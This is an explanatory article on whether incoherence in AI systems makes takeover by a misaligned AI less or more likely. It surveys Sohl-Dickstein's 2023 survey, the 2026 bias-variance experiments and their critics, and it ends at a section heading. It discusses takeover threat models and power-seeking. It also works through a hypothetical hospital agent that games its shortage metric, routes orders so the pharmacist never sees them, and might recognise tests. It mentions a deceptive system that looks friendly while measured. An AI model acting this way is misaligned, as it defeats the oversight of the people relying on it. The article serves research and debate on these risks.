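# Incoherence in AI systems: does it make misalignment less dangerous or more?

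## Coherent beliefs, coherent goals and the argument for AI takeover

An AI system is incoherent if its beliefs don't fit together, if its aims don't fit together, or if what it does at one time doesn't fit with what it does at another. A chatbot that gives a different birth date for the same person each time someone asks is incoherent in a small way. So is a coding assistant that spends an hour adding a feature and the next hour deleting it. Incoherence is a topic in AI safety, the study of how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. It bears on misalignment, one of the field's main worries, in which a system pursues, or is disposed to pursue, ends its makers did not intend.

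Researchers worry most about a strategic takeover, in which a misaligned AI plans to gain lasting control over people and succeeds. An accident, by contrast, is harm that no one, including the AI, intended. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the difference by comparing a power-seeking AI to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, as the AI would, or work against the people containing it.

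Planning of that kind seems to require a good deal of coherence. In a 2023 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot-mess hypothesis, which holds that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, and supported it with a small survey. If he is right, takeover may be less likely than many people fear, and erratic accidents more likely.

### The argument in four steps

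The case for expecting a takeover comes in several lengths. Sohl-Dickstein sketches it in four steps, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets it out in three before attacking it, and Carlsmith defends a version with six premises. Their common core is roughly this:

1. *Capability.* Developers will build AI systems that outperform people at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
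2. *Aims.* Some of these systems will have aims, and will choose actions because of where the actions lead.
3. *Error.* Those aims will differ, perhaps only slightly, from the ones their makers intended.
4. *Power.* Money, computing power, influence and protection from shutdown help with almost any aim, so the systems will go after them at people's expense.

Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, though he called his estimate highly unstable.

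The power step rests on an idea that philosophers call instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims within it. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The argument for takeover needs the strongest, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

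This objection does not depend on incoherence. The man who leaves the bank alone is coherent, and a system could likewise be perfectly coherent, want power for something, and still not take it. In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that one has to weigh all of a system's options, considering its chance of success, what it would have to do to take over, and how content it would be if it didn't. But he adds that if a system could take over very easily and by many different routes, even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. The dispute then depends on how easy takeover would be and how much the system cares about anything that takeover would damage.

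### What "coherence" can mean

People arguing about coherence often have different properties in mind. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' errors grow more "incoherent" over longer reasoning. Its measure of incoherence covered only whether a model's errors agree from one attempt to the next. One of the researchers conceded that the word had caused confusion, in the discussion beneath the critique *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*. Five terms help to distinguish these properties.

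A *world model* is the information inside a system about how its surroundings are arranged and how they change when it acts. A cook's model of her own kitchen, for example, includes where the pans hang and which knob lights the back burner.

*Belief coherence* is how far a system's beliefs agree with one another. A man who says at 8:30 that his train leaves at 9:00 and that he has an hour to spare has conflicting beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) say that a language model's beliefs should be at least roughly logically consistent, that its degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, and that its answers should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. For example, a model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should accept "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein define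 a belief as something inside the model that marks a statement as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They leave open whether current models have any beliefs.

*Goal coherence* is how far one stable set of aims explains a system's choices. A shopper who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples has low goal coherence about fruit, and a trader could charge her for a series of swaps that leaves her with the fruit she started with. Grace uses a similar cycle to show that noticing the problem may not fix it, because someone who changes one ranking may end up with another cycle.

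The test is partly whether treating a system as having a goal makes it easier to predict. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* contrasts a rat looking for food with an infected ant whose behaviour partly serves its survival and partly works against it. Treating the rat as food-seeking makes it easier to predict, while treating the ant as having one purpose makes it harder. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it in under a certain number of minutes. An observer has to decide beforehand what counts as a goal, and the result depends partly on that decision.

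*Run-to-run consistency* is whether a system does the same thing when it gets the same task again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured it in 15 models working as agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools over many steps. They gave each agent every task five times and scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. All the models scored low, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. A high score does not show that an agent behaves well, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals its user never wanted.

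*Long-run coherence* is how well a system keeps to one aim and one account of the facts over many steps. Someone who goes upstairs for his glasses, makes the bed and comes down without them has briefly lost it. An agent that loses track of its aim at the same point in every attempt has run-to-run consistency but poor long-run coherence.

### Where the argument needs coherence

The capability step also seems to require some coherence, because a system that cannot retain a fact for a week cannot do a week's research. Developers who want AI to carry out long projects therefore have reason to train it to stay coherent over long periods. Several people discussing *The Hot Mess of AI* made this reply to the hot-mess hypothesis. It is a good reply, but a system that is coherent when doing assigned work may not be coherent when pursuing some other goal.

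The step about the AI's aims depends on goal coherence. Grace imagines a machine made of a vast number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not search for new ways to get the house tidy or to make itself more single-minded. A thermostat that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is at the far end of her scale. Grace suspects that customers would often prefer something closer to the reflex machine, because a system that follows its role is easier to live with than one that improvises.

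The error step yields a single adversary only if the errors point the same way. If a thousand copies of a system each miss the intended aim in a different direction, they cause their owners plenty of trouble, but they share no wrong aim. So the step needs some consistency between runs as well as goal coherence. One of the hot-mess researchers made much the same point in reply to critics, saying that where variation dominates a system's errors, any goal it wrongly pursues should differ between copies or over time.

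The power step requires the most coherence. Carlsmith's dangerous system plans "on the basis of models of the world", and it must be able to use those models to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* requires the system's estimate of its own chances to be "at least decently well-calibrated". The system also needs long-run coherence, since a plan fails if the system drops it a week later, and it must care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. For example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains little from stealing computers.

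The argument for AI takeover requires some degree of coherence in both an AI's beliefs and its goals. Carlsmith observes in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* that people seek power even though much human behaviour comes from habit, impulse and gut feeling.

### Consistent and false

Coherent beliefs need not be true. The connections in last year's railway timetable are all consistent with one another, but a traveller who relies on it can miss her train. More generally, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a set of answers that correctly described some other possible world would pass every test of coherence, so coherence alone cannot show that a model is tracking the truth about this one.

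Coherent beliefs can be false, but a system with only true beliefs would have to be coherent, because two beliefs that contradict each other cannot both be true. Contradictions therefore reveal errors even when testers do not know the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even or an odd number of stars, but a model that gives 70% to "even" and 60% to "odd" must be wrong somewhere, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Yet one contradiction in a large body of beliefs may do little damage, while a consistent error can spoil every plan that relies on it. Coherent but false beliefs about its opponents would likewise be a poor basis for an AI's takeover plan.

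### One hospital agent, four ways

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order its drugs. The agent reads stock records, forecasts what the wards will use and buys from suppliers. The hospital wants patients to get the drugs they need at a reasonable cost.

*Coherent beliefs and coherent goals.* If the agent's beliefs are true and its goals are the hospital's, it is a good purchasing system. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might instead work to keep the number of *recorded* shortages at zero. It notices that a shortage counts only when a ward requests a drug in the catalogue, so it begins to remove rarely used drugs from the catalogue. It may also notice that the chief pharmacist could reverse this, and arrange its orders so that they never reach her desk. This is the takeover argument on a small scale. The harm could be grave and could grow for months while the reports showed no shortages,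 until a poisoned patient needed an antidote that the hospital no longer stocked. Because the agent would do the same thing every time, a tester who asked the right question beforehand might catch the problem, unless the agent could recognise the test.

The agent's beliefs may also be coherent but false. Suppose it believes that every 5-millilitre vial holds 10 millilitres. Its forecasts, invoices and stock totals all agree, but it buys only half of what the wards need. Checking these figures against one another would not reveal the mistake, though anyone holding a vial would see it immediately.

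An agent with *coherent beliefs and incoherent goals* knows exactly what is on the shelves, but its reason for buying keeps changing. On Monday it is saving money and cancels the insulin. On Tuesday it is preventing shortages and buys insulin back at emergency prices. On Wednesday it is reducing waste and returns part of the delivery. It will not manage a six-month scheme to get around the pharmacist, but it can still do a day's damage very competently because it understands the hospital well. A one-day test would show a sensible purchase, and only someone who read several weeks of orders together would see the problem.

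*Incoherent beliefs and coherent goals.* The agent consistently tries to keep the wards supplied, but it treats paracetamol and acetaminophen, two names for one drug, as different products. It believes the store room is full of paracetamol but has no acetaminophen, so it orders more. Its steady goal makes the error worse, because it keeps ordering until the budget for other drugs runs short. If its goal were wrong, a scheme against the pharmacist would be liable to fail wherever two of its beliefs conflicted, for instance about which orders she has to approve. Asking the agent the same question under both names would reveal the error in advance, if someone thought to ask.

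*Incoherent beliefs and incoherent goals.* The orders now follow no single purpose and no single account of the stock. One week the agent buys ten times the potassium chloride the hospital could use, and the next week it buys none. The most harm it can do depends on what the hospital allows it to buy and how quickly someone notices. If it behaves like this every day, a trial will reveal the problem on the first day and the hospital will send it back. An agent that is only rarely incoherent is harder to catch. If it places 500 orders a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being senseless, it will place a senseless order every 20 days on average, and a two-week trial will have about an even chance of finding none.

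### Two readings of incoherence

On the reassuring reading, an incoherent system cannot carry out a long plan against people, because its aims shift before the plan is complete or its beliefs contradict each other at an important step. *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein also finds it reassuring that incoherence would be obvious throughout development, whereas a coherent misaligned system might cooperate until the day it turned on people. The hospital's arithmetic suggests, however, that testers see incoherence early only when it is common.

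Sohl-Dickstein also raises an objection to his own argument, which is that what a system can achieve depends roughly on its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If ability triples while the coherent share halves, the product still rises by half. A commenter on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* went further, concluding that a less coherent agent could permanently disempower a more coherent one if it were sufficiently more intelligent.

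Some argue that a powerful but fragmented system is dangerous because no one can predict how it will fail. The forum post *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* calls incoherence the most pressing danger because companies are already putting error-prone agents into everything. Its author expects the most common failure to be an agent that reads a safety-relevant fact early in a long task and has lost track of it by the time it acts, but the post offers no experimental evidence for this. Rabanser and colleagues adopt a principle from aviation and nuclear power, that failures people can foresee are better than failures they can't, even if the unforeseeable ones happen less often. Carlsmith observes, however, that a system that is not seeking power can do harm only with the power it already has and will not resist when people intervene. This is somewhat reassuring in a hospital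 store room, but less so where a single action cannot be undone.

Both readings could be correct, because they concern different harms. Incoherence makes a takeover less likely only if systems' beliefs and goals stay fragmented as they grow more capable and take on longer tasks, and only if the fragmentation affects the particular beliefs and goals a takeover would need. The more alarming reading depends on incoherence causing failures that are rare enough to get through testing but serious enough to matter.

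## The 2023 survey that ranked 60 entities by intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein observed that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they sabotage themselves and keep changing their objectives. He saw something similar in the language models of the time. When one misbehaved, it was almost never pursuing a clear goal of its own in place of its instructions, and small things, such as the phrasing of the request or the random numbers the software drew, could change what it did. He also argued more generally that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, which should be harder for more complex systems to satisfy.

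He thought the argument for takeover depends on the opposite assumption, that a superintelligent machine would be "supercoherent", or much more coherent than any person or institution. He tested this assumption by asking people for their judgements, because neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed measure. The takeover argument relies on the same loose concepts anyway.

### How the ranking worked

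He recruited 14 scientists he knew personally, all with a background in neuroscience, machine learning or both. One of them listed well-known machine-learning models, another listed non-human organisms, a third listed well-known people, and a fourth listed institutions such as companies and governments. Together the lists had 60 entries. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (One person both listed the organisms and ranked by intelligence, which may be why Hägele and colleagues, who present the survey alongside their own experiments, count 15 subjects.)

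The first group answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" A note told them to judge capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used it. The second group got one question in three wordings, which asked:

- how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to "optimize a single fixed utility function" (a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are);
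- how well its behaviour fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals";
- how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each one. No rater ranked both intelligence and coherence, so nobody could adjust one ranking to suit the other.

Sohl-Dickstein then averaged the rankings. Higher intelligence went with lower coherence among living creatures (people included), among organisations and among machine-learning models. At the same estimated intelligence, the raters judged machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this difference, since it tends to keep extra intelligence only where the animal uses it.

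Sohl-Dickstein himself says that comparisons between classes are shaky. One rater put every organisation above every individual person in intelligence, because organisations consist of people and the rater saw no other way to compare them. In the forum discussion of the essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter who went through the data found that only two of the five intelligence raters had put the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. The commenter also noticed that Sohl-Dickstein gives no chart for people alone, and thought the rankings of people gave his hypothesis little support. Those rankings aren't strong evidence against the hypothesis either, because the person who listed the humans was uncomfortable naming anyone widely thought stupid. The list therefore ran only from average to high intelligence, and a trend is harder to see over a narrow range.

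The raters' disagreement is a bigger problem. The five intelligence rankings were similar, but the six coherence rankings differed wildly. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trends are larger than the error bars, so they remain despite the disagreement. But an average of six rankings means little if the raters had different properties in mind, and he says the disagreement should make readers suspicious of what the question measured. He calls the survey a pilot based on the subjective judgements of a small group of similar people. Anthropic, the AI company that published the 2026 follow-up, is careful to say that smarter entities "are subjectively judged to behave less coherently".

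### What the raters may have been judging

Several commenters, including one with the username Unnamed, suspected that the raters had given entities higher coherence scores for being simple. Sohl-Dickstein's diagram places a thermostat in the corner for unintelligent but supercoherent things. One commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it needs water, so it is a poor example of something pursuing a goal. It may still seem more coherent than a rat, because a simpler description covers everything it does. Lauro Langosco made the same point with a ball rolling downhill, which one can accurately describe as minimising its potential energy.

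An entity's intelligence may also change how people see its mistakes. Another commenter observed that a person who runs the heater with the window open seems muddled, while a thermostat that does the same seems only limited. Sohl-Dickstein had already made a similar point, writing that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand fewer of the crows' actions because crows are smarter.

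The three wordings also describe different things, as a commenter on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* points out. The first two suggest something with a few definite aims, whereas the third is about parts that work against each other. A doctor who plays the cello and is restoring a boat has no single purpose that an observer could easily write down, but her activities need not undermine each other. A man who joins a gym every January and gives up every February has a simple aim and keeps defeating it. Raters thinking of the first wording would probably rank the man higher, and raters thinking of the third would rank the doctor higher. This could account for much of their disagreement.

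The third wording is closer to what matters for takeover. Langosco points out that the worry is about systems pursuing objectives at all, and that the objectives don't have to be simple. Power could help an AI with forty tangled aims achieve most of them. None of the wordings is about beliefs, so the survey measures goal coherence at best and can't show whether smarter systems have more contradictory beliefs.

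Another commenter objected that the choice of organisations could have produced the trend among them. Suppose that out of 100 organisations, 25 are both clever and coherent, 25 are only clever, 25 are only coherent and 25 are neither, and that an organisation becomes well known only if it has at least one of these traits. Among the 75 well-known organisations, half of the clever ones are coherent, but all of the ones that are not clever are coherent. A ranking of the well-known organisations would therefore show a link between cleverness and incoherence that does not exist among all 100.

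The same thing could have happened with the machine-learning models, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known ones. That explanation doesn't work for ants and oak trees, which did not become familiar by being clever or single-minded. The commenter who raised the objection agrees, and offers simplicity as the explanation for them instead. Simplicity could explain the trend in all three classes, but so could a real relation between intelligence and incoherence, and the survey can't distinguish between the two. Sohl-Dickstein's proposed follow-up, which would vary the wording of the coherence question to see how the trend changes, might distinguish between them.

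### Raw and effective capability

Even if the trend is real, it may not make AI less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein's objection to his own argument amounts to a rough formula:

*effective capability = raw capability × the fraction applied coherently*

Suppose that a system's raw capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.3. It has become much more of a hot mess, but its effective capability has risen from 8 to 30. The coherent fraction would have to fall below 0.08 for the system to become less effective than it was at the start. The survey can't show whether coherence falls that fast, because it ranks entities without measuring how far apart they are. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that only experiments on effective capability could settle this.

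In this example, the leftover capability grows from 2 to 70. Some of it may go to waste, but the system's main purpose does not govern the effects of the rest. With these numbers, the change that makes a deliberate takeover more feasible also leaves much more room for accidents.

A commenter used the same multiplication to defend the argument for takeover. The commenter suggested replacing "intelligence" in the argument with "general competence", defined as intelligence times coherence. The argument then no longer assumes that coherence comes with intelligence. The survey doesn't test this version, because Sohl-Dickstein had told the intelligence raters to ignore how well an entity uses its abilities. The commenter added that the market would favour general competence anyway.

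This seems right as a reply to the claim that a dangerous AI must be supercoherent. But when capability is multiplied by coherence, a system with raw capability 100 and a coherent fraction of 0.3 gets the same score, 30, as one with raw capability 30 and perfect coherence, even though they differ in ways that matter for long plans. The two may be equally useful where effort simply adds up, as in drafting thousands of letters. If a plan has ten steps that must all go right, and the coherent fraction is the chance that any given step serves the plan, the less coherent system completes all ten about six times in a million. In practice it could often notice a failed step and try again, though perhaps not if the failure had alerted the people it was working against. So success at ordinary work may overstate a system's ability to carry out a takeover.

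### The amoebas' argument

The best-known reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* is a parody by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern in the essay's discussion. In it, an amoeba worries that humans will exterminate amoebas in pursuit of cleaner food. A second amoeba surveys microbes, people and institutions, finds that the more intelligent ones are less coherent, and concludes that the danger is small, while people continue to pour bleach down the drain.

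Gwern reads Sohl-Dickstein as assuming that an agent can harm another only if it is more coherent. That is false, since powerful agents harm weaker ones all the time, sometimes on purpose and often without noticing. Gwern observes that the US Congress may rank near the bottom for coherence, but people still have to obey its laws. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* calls this comment a sufficient refutation of Sohl-Dickstein's essay.

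The parody weakens Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion that people should worry less about an existential threat from misaligned AI, because a much stronger agent may not need a consistent goal to wipe out a weaker one. It doesn't show that he thought incoherent AI would be harmless, since he expected it to cause something like industrial accidents or misinformation. People drove the dodo extinct without planning to, but they have also always killed amoebas, and amoebas are still everywhere. How much an incoherent but powerful agent destroys depends on how far its activities change the conditions the weaker one lives in.

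Gwern also considers a more modest premise, that a less coherent agent is less likely to do harm than its power alone would suggest. One would then have to know how much less likely, and whether estimates of its power already allow for the incoherence. For example, people usually judge a government's power by what it gets done despite its infighting, so subtracting the infighting again would count it twice. Sohl-Dickstein's formula avoids this double counting only if someone can measure raw capability separately from results. His survey did not ask about harm, though he suggests that a later one might ask how much damage each entity can do.

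### Incoherence as an early warning

Sohl-Dickstein also took comfort in the idea that incoherence "will be obvious at every stage of development". Testers will notice a system that contradicts itself every few minutes, but developers don't have to fix the problem. When he wrote the essay, researchers already knew that rephrasing a question could change a language model's answer, and companies were still selling access to these models.

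Visible incoherence also doesn't rule out a hidden aim. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* argues that a deceptive system might look incoherent but friendly for as long as people were measuring it. So the warning helps with incoherence that testers can see, but much less with a coherent aim underneath it.

Sohl-Dickstein proposes a second warning sign. If his trend broke down and intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should start to worry about the more frightening kind of misalignment. This could happen because sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organisation with a mission. Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* brought the essay to another forum, where a reader doubted that a trend among humans and animals would carry over to AI,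 which is created so differently.

That alarm would also go off for improvements that everyone wants, such as a coding agent becoming more coherent and no longer deleting its own work. The alarm also needs a measure of coherence, and six trained scientists with the same list and the same question could not agree on one. Sohl-Dickstein thought that finding a better measure would be a major research contribution. For animals and organisations, he suggested estimating how much of a scarce resource, such as food or money, goes to things other than survival or the organisation's mission. For machine-learning models, he suggested checking whether performance holds up when the task or the random seed changes slightly. In 2026 he and Hägele's team tried something close to this check.

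## Measuring whether model errors are systematic or random

Researchers can also study coherence without a panel of raters, by asking a model the same question many times and checking whether it makes the same mistakes. Hägele and four colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, published experiments of this kind in January 2026. They wanted to know whether very capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing something its makers did not intend or by doing nonsensical things that serve no goal.

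### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Suppose two archers keep missing the bullseye. One lands every arrow a hand's width to the left, while the other's arrows scatter evenly around the centre. Statisticians call a steady miss bias and scatter variance. If they measure error by squared distance, the two add up exactly:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between single answers and their own average. Hägele and colleagues then define

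*error-incoherence = variance ÷ error*

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time. A score of 1 means its answers are right on average and all of its error is random. Because the score is the ratio of random error to total error, a model that rarely errs can score as high as one that errs constantly.

An answer to a multiple-choice question with four options can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose A is correct, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always answers B gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which is off by 1 in two places, so its error is 1² + 1² = 2. Its average answer is also (0, 1, 0, 0), so all of the error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0.

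Another model answers A, the correct option, 70% of the time and each other option 10% of the time. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which gives a bias² of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. It is wrong 30% of the time and each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so its average error is 0.6. Subtracting the bias² leaves a variance of 0.48, and the error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8.

However, the measure can classify deliberate errors almost entirely as noise. Suppose a model knows the answer is A but deliberately picks B in a random 1% of its runs. Its bias² is 0.0002 and its error is 0.02, so its error-incoherence is 0.99, even though all of its errors are the same and deliberate. If the model instead picks B on every run of one question in a hundred and answers the other 99 correctly, it picks B just as often, but all of the error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If B meant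 paying money into the wrong account, either model would misdirect one payment in a hundred.

The measure captures how consistent a model's mistakes are across runs. It gives no information about what the model believes or wants beyond what one can infer from the pattern of those mistakes.

Most of the published results use a different error, which suits models that state probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 50% costs 0.69 and one of 1% costs 4.6. It splits in a similar way:

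*error = D(truth, average answer) + average of D(average answer, single answer)*

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The term containing the truth corresponds to bias², and the other corresponds to variance. To find the average answer, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescales the result to add up to 100%. Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with squared error, but this method of averaging matters for one of the objections below.

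### Thirty attempts at every question

The main subjects were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. All of them are reasoning models from 2025, which write out their working before they answer. They faced several kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, both multiple-choice;
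- SWE-bench Verified, 500 repairs to real software, which automatic tests check;
- safety questions, for example about how the model would react to being disconnected.

The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at every question. For most of the multiple-choice questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples and took three answers with each set, so the measured variation includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness between answers to the same prompt. They checked on o3-mini that the overall averages stabilize at around 30 attempts, though the figures for a single question may not. Thirty attempts would often fail to reveal that a model picks B 1% of the time, because on any one question it has about a 74% chance of answering A all 30 times.

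Answers to some questions varied widely. On a question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

### Longer reasoning goes with more scatter

The firmest result is that variance made up a larger share of a model's error when its reasoning was longer or it took more actions. This was true on every task and for every model. On the software repairs, it was true whether the researchers counted actions, all the text the model produced or only its reasoning.

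Long reasoning could simply be a sign of a hard question. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning.

One critic accepted the correlation but explained it differently. A few lines of plausible reasoning may support only one of the four options, while a few pages can support nearly any of them. Answers from long attempts would then vary more whichever model was reasoning, so the result would reflect the questions rather than the models. Comparing attempts at the same question cannot rule out this explanation.

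The researchers also varied the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. Raising it improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So errors became more scattered when a model happened to reason for longer than usual, but mostly not when the experimenters made it do so. This suggests that long reasoning is partly a symptom of a model having gone wrong and continuing to reason. The test isn't clean, though, because the companies do not publish what the setting changes. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct mistakes.

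Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examines 914 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified and finds that the agent's work became incoherent in 63.7% of the longest quarter of runs and 21.7% of the shortest quarter. But many of these agents were thrashing about in confusion, which probably made their runs longer. In another kind of failure, the agent found a nearly correct repair early and then spoiled it with overconfident attempts to improve it. This accounted for about a tenth of the failures regardless of run length, so shorter runs would not have prevented it.

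A commenter on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* thought the finding was trivial. They argued that everyone makes more slips on harder tasks, but difficulty alone gives a model no reason to pursue a wrong goal more often, so the share of errors that are slips has to rise. This doesn't explain why attempts at the same question differ. But it does show a limit to what these tasks can reveal about misalignment, since a chemistry question gives a model little opportunity to pursue some other goal.

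### Larger models and harder questions

The results on model size are more mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long a large Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. On the easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence fell with size. On the hardest group, bias fell faster, so error-incoherence rose. Qwen3 showed the same pattern on GPQA. Google's Gemma 3 models also became more error-incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Across these tests, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

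An earlier study, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found the reverse of the hard-question trend. It counted how often a model gave the same wrong answer in all of 16 attempts. In larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, wrong answers that varied were much rarer, while repeated ones were about as common or more common, so the larger models' errors were more systematic. The two studies need not conflict, because Tan and colleagues used short factual questions, which may be closer to the easy end of MMLU.

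The clearest case of scatter persisting after bias has shrunk comes from very small models. Hägele and colleagues wrote an optimizer, a procedure that changes some numbers step by step to make a quantity as small as possible. They used it to minimize a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function and recorded 20,000 runs. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each next step. The smallest had about 47,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the largest about 5 million.

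Each trained model then ran its own 2,048-step descent from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias meant that the end points clustered around the wrong place, and variance meant that they spread out around the right one. Both shrank as the models grew, but bias shrank much faster. The researchers conclude that models learn what to aim at sooner than they learn to get there reliably. The variance came from differences between starting points, because the models always chose the most likely next digit and so always reached the same end point from the same start.

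Robert M argues in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that this experiment is almost no evidence about superintelligent AI. He says the small models missed the bottom because they weren't good enough to reach it, not because they were inclined to go somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that regularities in toy systems have often held in large language models too, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments.

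But the design of the experiment favours his conclusion, because the training examples correctly demonstrated a single goal. Models can learn a wrong goal when their training is consistent with more than one goal. A commenter gave the example of an AI that played a platform game and learned to move right instead of going for the coin. That failure was systematic, and a failure of that kind could not have occurred in the bowl experiment.

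Robert M also accuses the researchers of selective emphasis. They write in their abstract that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but he finds that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. He had first written that it improved in almost every experiment, and corrected this after a commenter objected. He regards the upward trends in incoherence for Qwen3 as noise. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's comparison show a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence.

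However, those two settings are the bowl and the 2023 survey of opinions. Only the third uses real language models, and there he agrees that the relationship is mixed. The results do support his more careful claim that greater intelligence does not *consistently* make errors more coherent.

### A ratio that rises as models improve

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, October 2026) re-examined the raw data and found a problem with the comparisons of size, caused by the way the KL version averages answers.

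A model that answers with a single letter is treated as giving that letter a probability of 100% and the others zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the calculation replaces it with one in a trillion, whose logarithm is about −27.6. For the earlier example of a model that answers A 70% of the time and each other option 10% of the time, the average logarithm is −8.3 for A and −24.9 for each of the others, which makes A about 16 million times as probable as any other option. The "average answer" is therefore almost exactly A, so the bias disappears and the score rises from 0.8 to about 1. The same happens on any question where the right answer has a clear lead, however rarely the model gets it wrong.

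Graham and colleagues illustrate this with invented votes on a three-option question whose correct answer is A. The last column of the table shows the result of using squared error on the same votes.

| Votes for A, B and C | Error-incoherence (KL) | Error-incoherence (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

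Under the KL version, a model that is right eight times out of nine is more incoherent than one that guesses. Squared error also gives the more accurate model the highest incoherence score, with an even larger gap between it and the guessing model.

Over a set of questions, the KL ratio is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to 50 questions and answers the other 50 correctly eight times out of ten. That makes 100 departures and 600 wrong answers, a ratio of 0.17. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time to 10 questions and answers the other 90 correctly nine times out of ten. That makes 90 departures and 190 wrong answers, a ratio of 0.47. The larger model departs from its usual answer less often, but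 its error-incoherence is nearly three times as high.

Graham and colleagues then tried four more familiar measures on the same data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA.

None of this makes the original numbers wrong. About half of the larger model's mistakes in the example are slips on questions it can answer, which is useful to know when deciding how to reduce them. But a rising ratio doesn't show that a model has become more of a hot mess, and in these data the models became less of one. The finding about length is harder to explain away like this, because accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which by itself would tend to push the ratio down.

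### Averaging many answers

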